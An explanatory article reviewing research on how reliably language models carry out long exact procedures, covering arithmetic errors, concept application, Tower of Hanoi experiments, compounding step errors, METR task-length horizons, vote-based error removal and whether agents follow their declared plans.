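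Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63 percent of GPT-5's errors, 88 percent of Claude's and 92 percent of Gemini's. In one, the model in effect shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to only 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to exactly 10. These borderline carries are hard for a model that answers immediately, because it writes the sum from left to right and has to get each carry right before it has written the columns to the right that produce it.

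GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. The program that prepares its input splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and only those lengths divide evenly. So some of the errors depend on how the digits are grouped, which developers can change without replacing the architecture.

Reasoning text further weakens the architectural claim. Zhang cites a proof that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve if it writes T intermediate steps. The proof shows only that such a network exists, and training may not produce it. Still, it means the architecture limits how much work a model can do for each token it writes, not what it can do with enough writing. Zhang excludes tools and reasoning aids from the analysis as workarounds, but people also multiply large numbers on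 paper, so a user has little reason to object when a model does the same.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A definition can also work as a procedure. Anyone who knows that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can check a poem by counting. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a line to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". Asked whether those two words rhyme, it answered correctly that they do not.

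Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation *f\**. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, because human misunderstandings tend to be systematic. For example, someone who believes that haikus run 5-8-5 will get all of them wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every common misunderstanding, and the researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the keystone agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation differs from *f\** elsewhere.

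Examiners infer general understanding from a few answers. The same inference is valid for a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do.

The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether examples fitted, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Depending on the model, 23 to 62 percent of the written examples and 29 to 52 percent of the edits were wrong. The models misjudged about 24 to 33 percent of the examples. The published rates for this task are 0.47 to 0.66 because the researchers doubled them so that 1 would mean guessing.

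Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, did so in about 1 percent. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in only 2 percent of cases but still got about half of the edits wrong.

The weak point is the researchers' treatment of a correct definition as a keystone, which implies that any person who can define a concept can also apply it. They support this assumption with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but report no human error rates on the same tasks. Ryle's example of a chess player who recites every maxim and still plays stupidly suggests that a correct definition is weaker evidence of a person's understanding than examiners assume. If so, the results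 are poor evidence that models misunderstand concepts in a uniquely non-human way, though they are still good evidence that a correct definition does not guarantee correct use.

When the researchers required a model to judge four examples correctly as well as define the concept, their measure of understanding rose from 0.19 to 0.40. To count as understanding a concept, a model then had to get ten further questions right, which a model with 85 percent accuracy per question would do only about one time in five. Even so, the researchers learned much more from a few practical questions than from the definition alone.

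### Puzzles with the solution supplied

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested longer procedures with puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The player moves each smaller stack in the same way. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

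The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap sides; Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning text, and they also tested o3-mini. A simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning text did at least as well as those with it. Reasoning text helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limits.

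In a further test, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. They may have already known this famous algorithm, in which case the prompt added nothing new. But providing the algorithm also made no real difference in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. This suggests that finding the method was not the models' main problem.

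Claude's errors also suggest that it was not running a procedure with steady reliability. It made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so Claude failed at a move it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt in which a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost track of the disks. It had to move seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. After 22 correct moves, it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept listing invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived.

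### What the replies answer

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen has since called it a joke full of errors (reported in The Decoder), but several of its arguments are easy to check.

One explanation for the failures is that long solutions do not fit into the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger Hanoi puzzles from their results. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move, and with eight disks the first wrong move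 typically came at around move 40.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth.

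Random sampling of tokens does not explain the collapse either. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. When Shojaee and colleagues reran it so that it always picked the most probable token, it failed at eight. A later system, however, completed more than a million Hanoi moves without error by treating each move as a separate task and choosing it by vote.

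Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original test counted models as failing on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and point out that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried solvable versions, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved as many as 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, in up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

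Length alone therefore does not make a model fail. With a boat that holds four, one pair can stay aboard and fetch the others one pair at a time. The model then has little to keep track of except which pair comes next, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi it has to keep track of every disk.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point, asking why a model that can solve the puzzle by running code should be judged without it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

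The programs counter the suggestion that the models do not understand the puzzle, but writing one is closer to explaining the method than to carrying it out. The program is the short rule for moving a stack, written in exact notation, and it is essentially the same for three disks as for 15. The computer that runs it produces the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks. Lawsen's result therefore does not refute the supplied-algorithm finding. Together, the two experiments clearly show the knowledge-execution gap, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write down the full method but could not follow it for long.

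### Following given steps in 2026

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow a procedure with no puzzle to solve. They gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of instructions such as "add the first result to the second", each of which combined two earlier results. On average, the models' first answer was right for 63 percent of the five-step lists and 20 percent of the 95-step lists. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points even for two large models, Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b.

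The models' average accuracy fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones. Besides getting sums wrong, the models often gave no readable answer or wrote out fewer steps than the list contained, and both problems were more common on the longest lists. Once the models had given a wrong answer, they almost never corrected it.

Part of the drop comes from very large numbers. Repeated multiplication produced results with up to about 190 digits, and the models did 35 points better on lists of additions or subtractions than on lists of multiplications or divisions. An error on such a list may reflect difficulty with huge numbers more than difficulty following instructions.

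Panda and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so their results are weak evidence about the best systems. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models got more than half of eight-digit multiplications right, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. No model could handle 15-digit numbers. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably handle longer problems. On this evidence, models can carry out short exact procedures without tools, but each becomes unreliable at some length, and a user cannot tell what that length is from the model's explanation of the method.

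### Having a computer run the procedure

The main remedy is to have the model write a program instead of carrying out the procedure itself. The harness runs the program on a computer and returns the output, and the model copies the result into its answer. The computer stores all the intermediate values, so the model no longer has to keep track of them.

In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script and stayed accurate even with very long numbers. Code execution leaves the model only a few small steps to carry out itself, but Gemini still made mistakes when it did not run any code or miscopied the output.

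More reasoning does not always help models use tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model tried to do a calculation in its reasoning text, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the code tool. Without reasoning text, the same model used the tool correctly. Tools can also improve a model's answers while making its explanations worse, which matters to users who need both. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), tools raised final performance by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' reasoning became shallower, and it grew less coherent the more often they called a tool.

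Software can also help when the model has to search for a solution without a procedure to follow. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models could make one move at a time and check the board for broken rules. This raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning from 28.6 to 33.3 percent on the same 84 puzzles, and models with weaker reasoning gained up to 30 percentage points.

Code helps much less where no exact procedure exists. A program can compare two numbers, but no simple calculation can determine whether an analogy works or whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. Mancoridis and colleagues needed behavioural scientists to label the posts in their test.

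Running a program also doesn't correct mistakes in it. If a Tower of Hanoi program swaps the destination and spare pegs, it will print 32,767 legal moves that take all 15 disks to the wrong peg. A simulator would catch that, because the goal is easy to state and check. It is harder to notice when the model has chosen the wrong procedure altogether. As decimals, 9.9 is greater than 9.11, but software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. A program that compares decimals would give the wrong answer to someone asking about versions, even though it compared the decimals correctly.

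## How small errors add up over many steps

Even a low error rate can make a long task almost impossible to finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *pⁿ*. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes ten steps without error 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time.

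The same formula gives the horizon, the length of task the model completes at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*):

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

At high accuracy, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that tests made up of short questions understate progress. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy adds less than one point to the score on such a test, but it extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

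A model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whatever its accuracy per step. On a task at the 50% horizon, the model makes 0.69 errors on average. To succeed 80% of the time, it can average only 0.22 errors, so the task has to be about a third as long.

### Repairing errors

Agents notice some of their mistakes. A programming agent may see a test fail and fix the code. If a model repairs a share *r* of its errors before later steps build on them, its error rate falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). A model with 99 percent step accuracy that repairs 90 percent of its errors leaves one wrong step in a thousand, which raises its 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

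But checking can also introduce errors. If the same model wrongly changes 1 percent of its correct steps, it adds 0.99 percentage points to the remaining 0.1 percent error rate. The total is 1.09 percent, slightly worse than with no checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that asking models to reconsider their answers can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and recommends that evaluations count these new errors as well as the errors fixed.

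### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant by giving the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The researchers supplied the method and the facts, so the task required only execution.

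The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without reasoning text. Every model except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point in 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn.

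The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as right if the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, so the models were getting worse at the individual additions, not just carrying old mistakes forward.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The longer input might have reduced the models' accuracy, or their own earlier mistakes might have. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, so the length of the input did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training on text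 prediction, because a long series of wrong sums makes another wrong sum a more likely continuation.

Larger models performed much better over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. They still got worse when the record contained errors, so size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning.

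Reasoning before answering helped more, at least in models trained to do it. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Models not trained to reason were still affected by earlier errors, even when told to reason step by step.

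Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns also helped it keep going for longer. Earlier turns are easy to drop in a running sum, where the last total contains everything the next step needs, but an agent that needs a detail from step 3 at step 90 can't simply drop them.

Asking models to check their totals worked less well. It made Gemma 3 models more accurate at first, but the extra text filled their input sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

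Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48 percent of failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, 33 percent in an online shopping test and 20 percent in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be imitating its own record, or it may simply not know what else to try.

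Finally, the researchers gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning text, even the largest models they tested could not handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. These numbers are from 2025 and don't show the limits of current models, but in the 2026 tests by Panda and colleagues, large open models' accuracy still fell steeply on long lists of instructions.

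### Measuring length in human time

Most work, unlike a running sum, has no easily counted steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases its focus on length on the observation that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require.

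Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task, typically six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for a task that takes a human time *t*:

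P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the probability is one half when *t* = *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

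METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The two horizons differ partly because longer tasks offer more chances to fail, and partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. It reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that it can do most of the harder ones too.

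The horizons have risen quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

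The individual values are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. METR warned that its task set at the time could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Barry (2026) also reports, in METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

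A one-week horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a week's work in any job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically, and its human experts know as little about the project as a new employee would. Models do worse when success depends on judgement. In the November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

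*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's chart with figures from research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the chart-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But the chart-based horizons are estimates extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so some of the difference may come from the extrapolation rather than the messiness of real work.

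### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the *pⁿ* model with minutes in place of steps, and it also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

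Some of METR's figures fit this prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 18 minutes, and METR measured about 20. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes, well above the measured 25, but this result depends on how the curve is fitted. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted a steeper curve to GPT-5's runs on METR's original tasks and got an 80% horizon that was 29 percent of the 50% horizon, close to Ord's figure of one third.

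Other analysts used the Weibull curve, which is more flexible because it lets the failure rate rise or fall with time. Zhao recounts that Hamilton (2026) found a falling rate for both people and leading models, and that Ord then concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. On this view, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that these curves cannot support that conclusion, because mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In this invented example, half of the tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 99.9 percent, and half are hard, with a step accuracy of 90 percent:

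| Steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant rate fitted at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 45% | 2% |

The average falls more and more slowly because the hard tasks have already failed and only the easy ones are left. The model seems to become more reliable during a task, although its step accuracy never changes within any task. The results of Panda and colleagues show the same pattern. If step accuracy had stayed constant at the level that fitted their five-step lists, the models would have got only 0.015 percent of the 95-step lists right, but they got 20 percent right. These results are averaged over many models and kinds of arithmetic, so they are little help in working out how any one model's accuracy changes along a list.

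METR's repeated runs also show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every task of a given length had a 50 percent chance of success, six independent runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3 percent of the time. For GPT-5, the runs all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models well overall, but less evenly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

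Zhao uses the repeated runs to check whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a half-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at an hour-long task succeeds. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the rate fell during a task, the second half hour would be safer than the first, so the long attempt would succeed more often than the pair of short ones.

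No model showed clear signs of a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate, which is what self-conditioning would produce. The evidence was weaker in METR's later data. Zhao could test five leading models there using runs from separate batches, and only three showed the pattern. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the pattern was no longer clear for any leading model. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute of human time, which could produce the same pattern. To rule that out, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

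The half-life is therefore a convenient approximation for moderate success rates but a poor one for high rates. A constant failure rate gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a logistic curve through its measured 50% and 80% horizons gives about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend too heavily on the method.

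### Voting on every move

One way to keep errors from multiplying over a long task is to remove them at each step before the next one begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER, which used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not trained to reason at length. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

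MAKER sends the model a separate request for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness includes that position in the next request. No request includes a long record of the game, so the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate, and its error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied the algorithm, with little benefit, but their models had to keep track of the whole solution.

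The system requests the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the first three answers settle the move if they match. After a two-to-one split, the leading move wins if it gets the next two votes.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability *p*. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong one wins. The winner has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance of settling on the right move is therefore

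1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of finishing without error. With *p* = 0.99, the odds for a single vote are 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies them by 99:

| Required lead *k* | Odds of the right move at one step | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | almost 0% |
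| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 takes about one more vote per move and raises the chance of success from 34 to 99 percent. Meyerson and colleagues needed only *k* = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini made roughly one error in a thousand moves. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of success.

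The method depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each request covered 1,000 moves, two correct replies would have to match on all of them, and most replies would contain an error. At 99 percent accuracy per step, voting on 1,000-move replies would be about 23,000 times as expensive as voting on single moves, according to the cost formula.

Voting also works only if different votes don't tend to share the same errors. The researchers first ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. The model made so few errors that this would usually happen by chance, so the check shows little. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The system reduced shared errors by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since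 both were signs that the model had become confused.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the right move gets 40 percent of the votes and a single wrong move gets the rest, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of choosing the right move from 40 percent to 23 percent. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with its running sums, perhaps because its answers tended to go wrong in the same way.

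MAKER also needs a known procedure. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every request, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle and needed only the current position and previous move to apply the strategy. Much long work lacks this structure. METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps in advance, and a model that sees only the system's current state will lack information it needs.

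## Following a plan or a diagnosis through a long task

An agent can write a plan and revise it as results come in, even when the steps of a job can't all be known at the start. It can also write down a diagnosis, such as that a port is congested, and choose actions based on it. In both cases, the model writes the plan or diagnosis early, and its actions then have to fit it for dozens of steps.

### Writing a plan that works

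Early studies tested only whether the plans were correct. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave models problems with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and used a program to check whether each plan reached its goal. They reported that GPT-4's plans worked about 12 percent of the time on average. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model can propose a plan but cannot guarantee that it is correct. They recommended having the model propose plans and separate checkers accept them or return them with criticism.

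Reasoning models soon did much better. In a follow-up by Valmeekam and colleagues later in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98 percent of the standard block problems, but only about 24 percent of larger ones that needed at least 20 moves. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Today's models can clearly plan, but unlike LAMA, they don't guarantee that the plans they return are valid, so their plans still need checking.

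A program can check these plans because the rules are complete and nothing unexpected happens. An agent that repairs software or uses a website doesn't have that advantage. Its plan may rest on a wrong guess. Even if the plan is right, nothing in the usual loop makes the agent follow it.

### Checking whether an agent kept its plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no plan and chose one action at a time. In the second, the model wrote a plan and the harness added it to the model's input, but the agent ran in the same loop as in the first. In the third, a program enforced the plan by deciding which part the agent worked on next.

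The plans came in four kinds, which the researchers call planning modes:

| Planning mode | How the program carries it out |
|---|---|
| Predefined | The model writes all the steps at the start, and the agent goes through them in order without changing them. |
| Sequential | The agent carries out one step, looks at the result and may rewrite the remaining steps. |
| Hierarchical | The model divides the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks, and the program hands these out one by one. |
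| Search | The model writes up to four alternative plans, the agent tries each from a fresh start, and a judge that can't see the official score picks the best attempt. |

The tests used three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified of real bugs in open-source software.

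To judge whether an agent in the second condition had kept its plan, a program removed any text that didn't call for an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The agent kept its plan if every step had a match in the planned order, even if the agent did other things in between. In one ALFWorld task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent went to two countertops before it took the mug, then did the rest in order. This counted as keeping the plan, but skipping the sink would have broken it. The program did not check whether each action worked.

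Oota and colleagues report that agents kept their plans in only about 22 to 45 percent of attempts on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified. That range leaves out their lowest result, 12 percent for Gemma on SWE-bench. On WebArena the rates were higher, at 68 percent for DeepSeek, 61 percent for Gemma and 42 percent for Qwen. (The paper's main text gives 65.6 to 69.1 percent for WebArena, which does not match its own table.)

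Agents kept longer plans less often. These are DeepSeek's results, in percent:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 45 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| WebArena | 68 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |

Some of the figures for long plans rest on very few cases. A constant error rate per step would also produce much of the decline, because one missing step breaks the whole plan. Doubling the length of a plan would then square the chance of following all of it. On WebArena, squaring the 69 percent for plans of four or five steps gives 47 percent for plans twice as long, and the measured figure for eight to ten steps is 45 percent. On Mind2Web, the same calculation gives 15 percent, against a measured 10 percent. The figures therefore give little reason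 to think that agents follow each step less reliably in longer plans, since the decline may simply come from having more steps to miss.

The percentages are rough because it is often debatable whether a free-form action was the planned one. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld attempts and agreed on 71, while chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

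### Having a program enforce the plan

DeepSeek's success rates show how much enforcement can help, and how unevenly:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, best mode | Enforced, mode chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (search) | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% (search) | 46.0% |
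| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% (search) | 5.1% |

Putting a plan in the input made little difference by itself, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with a plan than without one on two benchmarks. Under the best enforcement mode, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench.

On ALFWorld, search had the advantage of a little over three attempts per task on average. Oota and colleagues therefore let the agent without a plan try each task three times and had the same judge pick an attempt. That raised its success from 44 to 53 percent. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded gave only 60 percent, so extra attempts explain only part of DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, however, three attempts without a plan did about as well as search.

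The enforced modes also differ from the plain loop in ways besides enforcement. Hierarchical planning, for example, makes many more calls to the model. The predefined mode comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because the agent gets one fixed list and one attempt. On ALFWorld, it raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48 to 56 percent and Qwen's from 54 to 55. Gemma, which did badly with a plan as text, went from 15 to 52. On WebArena, DeepSeek's rate fell from 47 to 37 percent. Holding an agent to its list can greatly improve a weak agent, but most of DeepSeek's and Qwen's gains came from dividing up the task or trying alternatives.

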